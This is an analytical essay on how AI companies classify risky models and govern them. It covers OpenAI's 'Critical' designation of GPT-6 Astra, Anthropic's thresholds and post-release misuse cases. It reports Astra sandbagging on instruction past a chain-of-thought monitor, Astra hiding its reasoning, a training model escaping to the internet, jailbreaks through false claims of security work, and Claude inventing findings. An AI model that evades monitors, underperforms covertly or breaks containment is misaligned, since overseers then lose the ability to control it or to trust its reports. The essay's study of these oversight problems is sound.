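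Google reached the opposite conclusion five months later. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google added a category for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for this. These evaluations weaken the argument that nobody can test for persuasion before release, but they don't refute it, because a test that shows how far a chatbot moves opinions in a study might still be a poor predictor of how an election would go.

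### Persuasion returns under another name

In May 2026 the risk reappeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. This category includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with the law, so it probably brought the risk back more because of legal duties than because it changed its mind.

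OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and describes three tiers for each, although most of those for loss of control are provisional. It says its work on assessing manipulation is early and exploratory, and describes no tiers for it. It also says that monitoring after release and other measures outside the model may deal with manipulation risks better than tests before release.

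Monitoring can catch misuse that testing misses. If a hundred accounts ask for slightly different versions of the same political message, an analyst who sees the traffic can spot the campaign, while someone testing the model would see only a request for a short piece of political writing. But monitoring can't inform the release decision, because it starts after release. It is also much worse at detecting a model that gradually persuades people in ordinary conversations, since there may be no coordinated campaign to find.

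The same risk therefore falls outside one framework but inside the other, where OpenAI must justify accepting it. Without a tier or threshold, though, it is hard to see what result would make anyone delay a launch. The SAG could ask for more evidence, but it would not have to, whatever the score.

One of the replacements has since changed too. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values. One is human agency, which means models should help users make their own decisions. This is directly relevant to manipulation. OpenAI also said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, so this protection is still partly a goal.

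### The Grok images

In early 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people on a mass scale. The misuse was deliberate and had many victims, but it was not catastrophic as AI companies define the term.

OpenAI's criteria don't bind xAI, but they show why. The route to harm is obvious, and testers can easily measure how often a model agrees to make such an image. People could fake photographs in 2021, but a chatbot lets someone with no skill do it in seconds, so the harm is arguably new in its scale and ease. The victim may feel it immediately and can't recall every copy. Only severity keeps it off the list, because no number of images will reach a threshold set in deaths, grave injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, unless a company counts psychological harm as grave injury.

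OpenAI's lower threshold would make no difference, because it is also measured in deaths and financial losses. Google's manipulation category would also be a poor fit, because it concerns changes in beliefs and behaviour. The risk owners xAI had planned for weapons of mass destruction and cyber risks would not naturally be responsible for a photo-editing feature either.

It can easily look like ordinary product work to decide which edits such a feature allows, how strictly it filters requests and whether to release it before the filter is ready. A scandal can bring executives in later, but by then people have already made and copied the images. The usual reason for leaving smaller harms to product teams is that the company can correct its mistakes. That reason only partly applies here, because xAI could change Grok but couldn't undo the harm to people whose images were already circulating.

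### What a short list protects, and what it misses

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size. That is a sound reason, especially now that OpenAI releases models more often. If every dispute about spam or offensive pictures went to the SAG, its members would have less time to read a report on biological weapons, and they might start approving cases out of habit. Product and trust-and-safety staff also know much more about everyday abuse and can act on it faster.

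A short list works less well for harms that build up across many small incidents. Suppose a model helps criminals defraud 600,000 people of $2,000 each. The total loss of $1.2 billion would exceed OpenAI's lower floor if it came from one incident. But because each fraud is a separate case, they all stay with the platform safety team, which can close every one correctly without anyone asking whether the model should remain available in its present form.

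Risks that are easy to measure are also more likely to make the list. A company can test whether a model troubleshoots a laboratory procedure, so it sets thresholds and writes reports for that risk, and an executive makes a decision. If the company has no good test for manipulation, it has no score to report, and managers may see less reason to pay for a better test. Manipulation can then go without a good test for years, even though no one has decided that the risk is small.

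Adding every serious harm to the main list would bring back the problem of overload. It would be better to decide separately whether to test for a risk before release and whether to include it in the senior review process. OpenAI dropped both for persuasion in April 2025. A company might have good reasons to skip the tests and still want an executive to own the risk, read a regular report on it and have the power to restrict the model.

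Product teams could also have limits above which a pattern of small cases goes to senior leaders. The limit might be an estimated total loss over three months for fraud, and the number of people affected for sexualised images, since money is a poor measure of that harm. The company would have to set these limits before release, when nobody yet knows which product they will affect. Google's lower threshold is a step in this direction for weapons, but it depends on what a model can do, so it wouldn't catch harm that grows because millions of people use a fairly ordinary capability.

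Someone outside the product teams should also check what they leave out. OpenAI promises to review its framework at least once a year, and the SAG could use that review to look at the largest harms on neither of its lists. The platform safety team could bring its figures, and the SAG could record why each harm should stay off the lists. This would take perhaps a day or two a year and leave the high bar in place. If a company published these reasons, critics such as Bogen could also see whether it had lowered a risk's priority because the evidence had improved or because its models were getting close to the threshold.

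## What changes when a model is placed in a higher risk class?

When a company puts a model in a higher risk class, it usually strengthens the safeguards and limits who can use the most dangerous abilities. It seldom delays the release by much. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first reporting that the model might have reached the top class of its framework. In most of the other cases below, the company announced the class and the model together.

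| Model | What the rule required | Who decided | What the company did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | ASL-3 safeguards, unless staff could rule out that the model had reached the threshold | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Applied ASL-3 as a precaution | Released the same day |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | "High" safeguards for biology before release | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate, advised by the SAG | Applied them as a precaution | Released the same day, after preparations that OpenAI described in June |
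| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | "High" safeguards for cybersecurity before release | As above | Applied them as a precaution | Released the same day |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No limit on access | Anthropic | Gave access only to selected organisations | Open-ended |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Stronger safeguards if the model reached CB-2 | Anthropic | Concluded that it had not | No delay from the class |
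| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | A halt to development until OpenAI had specified "Critical" safeguards | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate, advised by the SAG | Paused some work, added safeguards and released the model with limits | 27 days from first warning to release |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (October 2026) | As for Astra | As for Astra | Kept Astra's protections and released the model widely | Class reported at release |

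### A precaution at Anthropic

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and no model it released before May 2025 needed more than ASL-2. Under its policy at the time, staff had to show that a new model was clearly below the next level's threshold. If they couldn't, the company had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which staff could not make that case. In one trial, people who used the model to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only ordinary internet resources. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, the day it released the model, and said it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold.

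The new level covered both misuse and theft. Classifiers screened conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them.

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day. Staff had determined that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, so it stayed at ASL-2. The two models are useful to compare because they came from the same company under the same commercial pressure. The higher class gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards but didn't delay its release relative to Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have delayed both models while it prepared ASL-3, but an outsider couldn't tell without the original launch plan.

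### CB-1, CB-2 and the Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons but not cyberattacks, so executives imposed Anthropic's tightest release restriction on their own judgement, without changing the model's risk class.

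Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1, for help to novices with known weapons, and CB-2, for new weapons on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. In June 2026 Anthropic reported, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. (A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a model.)

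CB-2's wording strongly affected that result. CB-2 requires a capable attacker, significant help and a new, extremely destructive weapon. Anthropic's finding appears to meet the first two conditions, so the decision depended on the third, and on whether the model could replace one of the few hundred specialists who might design such a weapon. If CB-2 had covered any mass-casualty weapon, known or new, Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the threshold. The policy's latest text took effect in July, a month after the finding, so staff may have applied slightly different wording.

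A well-funded team that uses the model to produce a known pathogen more quickly falls between the thresholds, because the team is too skilled to count under CB-1 and its weapon is too familiar to count under CB-2. This gap matters more for security than for classifiers. Classifiers can block a dangerous answer whoever asks for it, but a well-funded team is also the most likely to steal the weights and run the model without any classifier.

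Anthropic has a fair reason for setting CB-2 so high. Well-funded groups can already hire experts, and if any help to them were enough to cross the threshold, it might soon cover every good science model. But outsiders will find it hard to check the finding, because it depends on a judgement about a weapon nobody has built.

### "High" becomes a normal condition

OpenAI rates a model "High" if its abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if they create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a "Critical" model also needs them during development, even if the company never intends to release it.

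OpenAI first applied its "High" classification in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses websites and completes tasks for its user. The company had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but treated it as if it could. OpenAI had described its preparations for that threshold in June 2025, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In its framework, OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. When this works, the classification itself should cause little delay, because any delay will have happened earlier.

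The same thing happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach "High" before it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating in February 2026. It said "High" covers models that could develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first half of that description is close to the definition of "Critical". As with CB-2, the two classes differ by a few words: a "Critical" model can do this across many hardened systems, for flaws of every severity, without human help.

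Fourteen months after the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still applying its "High" classification for biology as a precaution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra passed the warning score on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI kept the model at "High" and said that further laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

Astra did not reach "Critical" for biology. OpenAI ran four tests of biological design, and the model scored below the warning level on each. On a test of predicting how well altered virus shells would package their contents, it scored 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600. OpenAI admits that these warning levels are hard to set, and for three of the tests it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also treats test results as a lower limit on what a model can do.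 Both points are reasons not to treat 0.528 as comfortably safe.

### Astra, August 7 to September 3

OpenAI was still tightening its research systems after the July break-in at Hugging Face when it got worrying results on a different model, Astra. On August 6, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, and it told the public the next day.

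A model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also "Critical" if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

On August 7 OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. It isolated the environments where staff tested the model, restricted its access to networks and tools, and improved the protection and encryption of its weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, with automated systems that read the model's reasoning and alert staff to risky actions.

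Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other Astra tasks also remained paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

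OpenAI also gave staff below executive level a duty to stop work. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an engineer can stop a run without an executive first agreeing that the danger is real.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, according to *Path to Astra*, and designated Astra "Critical" on September 1. It announced the release two days later. According to the system card, the SAG made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. The card mentions no disagreement between the two.

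### How strong was the evidence for "Critical"?

OpenAI's most persuasive evidence came from long tests against real software. Staff gave the model, Astra, a goal, source code, research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts watched for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of a browser's protected environment, but experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

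Scores on published tests were less informative. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. So OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

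Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could reasonably have used those results to argue that one browser and one operating system were not "many" hardened systems, and so kept Astra at "High". It chose the higher class instead, which counts in its favour. In the Mythos 5 finding, by contrast, a close reading of the threshold kept the model below it. The comparison is rough, though, because OpenAI could watch Astra attack a browser in a laboratory, while Anthropic could not ethically run the equivalent test for a new pathogen.

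### How much credit does the label deserve?

The Hugging Face incident and the warning about Astra came within weeks of each other, and OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down. Its posts contain enough detail to separate some of the effects of the incident from those of the warning.

| Kind of measure | After the Hugging Face incident | After OpenAI decided that Astra might be "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
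| Pauses | Tool-using work in research systems; two weeks of reinforcement learning, including some for Astra | Any Astra work below the new security requirements |
| Monitoring | Training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Every other use of Astra with tools |
| Security | Stronger isolation of research systems | The strictest controls for Astra and other cyber work; encryption of saved copies of Astra |
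| Access | No limit specific to Astra | Advanced cyber work only for a small group of testers at first |

The two-week pause was mostly a response to the incident. In its September account, OpenAI says it paused after the break-in because it needed to harden its training systems. The longer hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to a single cause. OpenAI meant that run for future versions of Astra and restarted it once new requirements for the training environment were in place. Those requirements responded to both the incident and the warning about Astra.

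Even the measures in the right-hand column may not all result from the higher classification. OpenAI had just learned that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws, and a careful company might have encrypted the model and monitored it closely for that reason alone. The best evidence that the class itself mattered is that the measures closely follow it. On August 7 OpenAI extended monitoring to all tool-using work with Astra, but not to all such work with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still classed as "High".

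OpenAI later imposed a broader pause, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training used a network configuration flaw to reach the internet on September 20, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. No change of risk class prompted this pause. Executives may find it easier to stop all such work after a visible failure than after a test result, although risk classes are meant to make them act before a failure.

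### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under OpenAI's framework, the company was to "halt further development" of a model at "Critical" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical" standard. In August, OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the stricter controls and never fully halted development.

Whether this broke the rule depends partly on the word "specified", because the halt would end once OpenAI had written down an adequate standard, even if engineers had not yet built everything in it. OpenAI could say it had such a standard on August 7, because it was already pausing work that fell below its new requirements. But on August 18 it wrote that it had defined and begun to implement stronger requirements over several weeks, which suggests that the standard was still being developed while some work on Astra continued. None of its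 posts from those weeks gives a date on which the SAG or anyone else approved a "Critical" standard, and the framework's list of example safeguards covers only "High".

OpenAI had another defence, since until September 1 it had said only that it could not rule out "Critical". Under its framework, OpenAI must add safeguards when it forecasts that a model will reach that level, but the halt applies only once the model reaches it. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 was stricter, because failing to rule out a threshold had the same consequences as crossing it. OpenAI's most demanding rule did not clearly apply during the 25 days when it would have been most disruptive. By the time the company classified Astra as "Critical", it also considered the safeguards good enough for release.

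On balance, OpenAI followed the purpose of the rule more closely than its wording. It held back substantial work, at what it called great cost, and didn't resume the largest run until new protections were in place. But when a rule requires a halt, outsiders should be able to tell whether one took place, and a dated standard naming the person who approved it would have made that clear.

### What users got

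The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity work, including writing proof-of-concept attacks, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to those abilities, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considers risky.

Ordinary users may notice the safeguards too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the system can mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. When this happens, a ChatGPT user may have to review the action before it continues, and for a developer using OpenAI's API, the task stops. A company has little reason to annoy paying customers without a serious concern, so these interruptions are fairly good evidence that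 the higher risk class changed the product.

The protections leave some risk. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, because Astra can better control what it reveals in its written reasoning.

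That weakness also affects the classification, because a company can only put a model in the right class if the model performs as well as it can in the tests. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect secret underperformance by Astra, although Astra did this on instruction and behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's other tests.

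### The second "Critical" model

By late October, OpenAI had classed a second general model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as "Critical". Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it to all users on several paid ChatGPT plans and to outside developers. It cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Terra, and OpenAI gave copying invoices into accounting software as an example of a suitable job.

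OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra, as its framework allows. If those protections work, OpenAI has no reason to repeat a month of preparation for a similar model. But low prices and wide access give attackers more chances to probe the safeguards, so OpenAI needs to estimate the residual risk again for each launch, even if it seemed acceptable for the previous one. In about eight weeks, the "Critical" class went from describing an unprecedented danger to including an office tool. OpenAI can still refuse to release a model when it has other doubts, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the class alone no longer suggests an unusual launch.

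### How rules move as models approach them

OpenAI softened its rule for "Critical" models before it had any. Under the 2023 framework, the company could not continue developing a model that still scored "critical" with its safeguards in place. In the 2025 version, OpenAI stopped retesting models with safeguards, a method it called flawed, and judged each safeguard separately instead. It can now sell a model with "Critical" abilities if it considers the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had a technical reason for the change, since a model that refuses a test question may still answer a cleverly worded version. But the change also removed a limit that might otherwise have applied to Astra.

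Companies can also change the tests. In the report on Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its older tests for "Critical" biology with three new ones. It said it had begun planning this before it tested Astra, and it gave a good reason for dropping one test: some versions of the model had found a clue to the answer in the name of a file setting. Astra scored far below the warning level on both old tests, so the switch did not change its class. OpenAI could show this only because it published the old tests' results one last time, and other companies would do well to do the same.

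OpenAI can also relax the rules under its clause on competitors' weaker safeguards. It reasons that its own safeguards achieve less when an attacker can use a competitor's model instead. Using the clause requires a public announcement. However, the SAG also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient in its ordinary review, and OpenAI promises no special announcement for this. A competitor with weak safeguards could therefore lower the standard without anyone invoking the clause. There is no sign of this in OpenAI's posts about Astra.

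Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by certain employees who already had access to systems that process the model's weights. Such theft is very hard to prevent, and a standard that nobody can meet isn't much use. But the timing looks bad, because Anthropic lowered the requirement just before it had to declare that it met the standard.

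The largest change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which no longer commits the company to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It also argued that pausing would keep it from doing safety research on the most advanced models.

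Nathan Calvin criticised the loss of unilateral commitments, and there is a good case for them. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company can most easily find a competitor who won't stop. If every developer uses its competitors as a reason to continue, none of them pauses. Anthropic also doesn't address, in its argument, that the pledge gave it a strong reason to build safeguards early, because a deadline is easier to miss when missing it has no consequence.

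Both sides have a point. One company's pause would do little to stop an attacker who can use an equally capable rival model. It would do much more if only that company's model had the dangerous ability, as may have been true of Mythos Preview for a time. Anthropic's condition about a lead is meant to account for this difference, but the company itself judges how far ahead it is.

Anthropic has since slowed down without the pledge. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. This voluntary delay shows that the company can still stop, but not whether it would stop for long enough if a competitor were about to overtake it.

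OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each shared capability threshold, so that careful companies do not fall behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

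OpenAI has also suggested relying less on risk classes. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. Developers then couldn't avoid this work by arguing that a model fell just short of "Critical". The dispute would instead be over whether the documentation was good enough, and OpenAI was still writing the framework for deciding that.

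## Who decides what to do when misuse is found after release?

At OpenAI, trained reviewers can ban a user themselves. If they think the user may hurt someone, the case can go to investigators. The investigators and the company's lawyers, who both report to chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, set and apply the standards for telling the police. OpenAI doesn't specify in its published rules who decides whether misuse is serious enough to reconsider the model itself.

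### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company usually handles suspected violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and a trained reviewer reads it in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. OpenAI bans users for serious breaches, tries to find their other accounts, and tries to block new ones. Banned users can appeal.

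Staff investigate a few cases more deeply and rate the overall risk against "structured criteria". If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, OpenAI tells the police. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI called its reviewers "a small team" with authority to ban accounts. Banning an account is therefore routine, while more senior people can be involved in calling the police.

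OpenAI also has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The plan itself is internal, but OpenAI summarises it in the Frontier Governance Framework.

| Step | What OpenAI describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, and warnings from regulators or the press | How sensitive the monitoring is |
| Triage | Staff decide whether the event is an AI safety incident | The definition they use |
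| Severity | Staff rate how serious it is | The levels, and who assigns them |
| Internal notice | Staff notify "appropriate internal teams" | Which teams, how quickly, and whether the SAG, the chief executive or the board must hear |
| Response | Response teams contain the incident and look for its cause | Who leads them, and who can restrict the model |
| Outside notice | Staff check whether the law requires a report and whether to contact anyone else | Who approves the report, and when victims must hear |

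OpenAI has good reason to keep some of this secret, because an attacker who knew what triggers an alert could stay just below the threshold. But publishing which executive must be told about the most serious incidents would help an attacker very little. OpenAI also has a 30-minute limit for checking security alerts about its own agents, but has published no comparable deadline for misuse by customers.

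A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, suggests what a fuller plan would contain. The institute asked companies whether they had a threshold for starting an emergency response, a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster. It also asked whether they had rehearsed an emergency and had tested their ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. OpenAI may do all of this internally, but its summary doesn't cover these points for misuse.

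It is also unclear how the two procedures connect. Investigators reviewing accounts could discover an AI safety incident, but OpenAI doesn't explain what makes an account case count as one. The analyst in the invented biology case could ban every suspicious user, as the first procedure requires, without anyone starting the second.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the authorities. She then killed five students and a staff member at a school before killing herself. With eight victims, the attack falls far below any company's threshold for catastrophic misuse, but OpenAI's handling of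 the account is unusually well documented.

The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the report as saying that some of them urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, and management declined. Fortune (2026), summarising the same report, writes as if the employees themselves decided against it. The two summaries therefore disagree on whether management overruled employees or the employees made the decision themselves.

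OpenAI gave its own account to Canada's AI minister on February 26. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers had considered whether the user broke the rules and whether to refer her to the police. The reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. O'Leary did not say who made the final decision.

Lawsuits by people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled it and Sam Altman ratified the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports Kwon's denial. He said that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, had no part in the original decision, that the investigators do not report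 to Lehane, and that public relations plays no role in such cases.

British Columbia's government makes a similar allegation in its own lawsuit. It alleges that reviewers recommended a referral and that leadership refused because the case did not meet a higher threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. These claims come from parties seeking damages, and the newspaper report may have influenced them, so they don't independently confirm that report. The conversations would help settle whether the threat looked credible in June 2025. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the province asked to see them and that OpenAI refused, though it shared them with the police after the shooting.

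### A standard for emergencies

OpenAI's 2025 standard for calling the police required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. The shooting came eight months after the flag, so a reviewer who took "imminent" literally could have applied the standard correctly and still decided not to call. The standard was designed to identify emergencies and made no clear provision for a user who seemed dangerous but had not set a date.

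That left the ban, which stopped the user from using one account but also meant OpenAI could no longer monitor her through it. She opened a second account, which the system meant to catch returning offenders missed. OpenAI found it only after her name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had relaxed its standard "several months ago", with advice from specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time before OpenAI could refer the case. She said OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today. That is easier to say after a shooting, but it suggests that both the standard and the reviewers' reading of the conversations affected the outcome.

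O'Leary wrote 16 days after the shooting, so at least some of the changes probably came before it. According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when it made them. If the new standard was in force by late 2025, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned in time to warn the police. O'Leary did not say whether it had tried to.

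In March 2026, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A company should do a similar review whenever it lowers a threshold, starting with the cases that came closest to the old threshold. It already has a list of these cases, and reviewing them would take days or weeks.

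A lower reporting threshold also has drawbacks. The police may visit someone who was writing a novel, and users may stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot that could have directed them to help. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues for openness about company practices over more police reports (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national reporting threshold because he doesn't trust companies to set their own. These positions are compatible, since a government could set the threshold and also require companies to publish how they apply it.

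OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. One referral, sent to Brazil through the FBI, concerned a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

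OpenAI is more precise about child-safety reports. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 sent to a US clearing house in the first half of 2026. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not listed the figures it will contain. The most useful addition would be the number of cases in which investigators recommended a referral and someone above them refused. Outsiders could then see how often more senior staff make the decision, without having to read anyone's conversations.

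### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company's Threat Intelligence team investigated. The team is part of the Safeguards organisation, which is responsible for Anthropic's defences.

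The investigation lasted ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities as it gathered evidence. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The private warnings seem to have begun during those ten days, but Anthropic gives no dates for them. The public learned of the attacks on November 13, about two months after detection, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025).

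Banning accounts one at a time limits the damage but can alert the attackers before investigators have found the other accounts. Waiting would reveal more of the operation but let the break-ins continue. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, which seems right when organisations are losing data. The report doesn't identify who made that choice, how the case's severity was rated or which executives were told. It also gives no start date for the campaign, so readers can't calculate how long the attackers worked unnoticed.

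Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account when it came out, partly because the company published no technical evidence that other defenders could check, such as the network addresses the attackers used. It also named no victims and did not explain how it had linked the group to China. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results, which made the operation less autonomous than the 80–90% estimate implies.

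Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story too, since it ends the report by arguing that defenders need Claude. But the report also embarrasses the company. The hackers persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms, which Anthropic would have had little reason to invent. The doubts weaken its claims about autonomy and Chinese sponsorship more than its basic account of detection, bans and warnings, although that account also rests on Anthropic's word.

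Google's Threat Intelligence Group does similar work on misuse of the company's Gemini models and publishes reports on the groups it finds. These investigators have an advantage over the reviewers who handle individual flags because they study the attacker rather than a single account.

### Why reviewing one case at a time can miss a campaign

The GTG-1002 hackers divided their work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. A reviewer who saw only one of them might reasonably have cleared it. Anthropic says it eventually detected the hackers because their activity was sustained.

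The same thing can happen when a group spreads its work over many accounts. Suppose a group uses 40 accounts, and the automated systems have an independent 5% chance of flagging each one. They will flag two on average (40 × 0.05), and the chance that they flag at least one is about 87% (1 − 0.95^40). But if the reviewer sees two minor breaches, bans both accounts and closes the cases, the other 38 accounts carry on, and the company's statistics will show two successful bans.

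Better detection wouldn't necessarily help, because if 20 flagged accounts went to 20 reviewers, each reviewer could still close their case as minor. Someone has to compare the cases, including closed ones, and look for connections such as shared payment details or unusually similar requests. Names for attacker groups make this easier because investigators can link new accounts to an attacker they already know. Anthropic uses many such names. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 for the company's September 2026 report on misuse.

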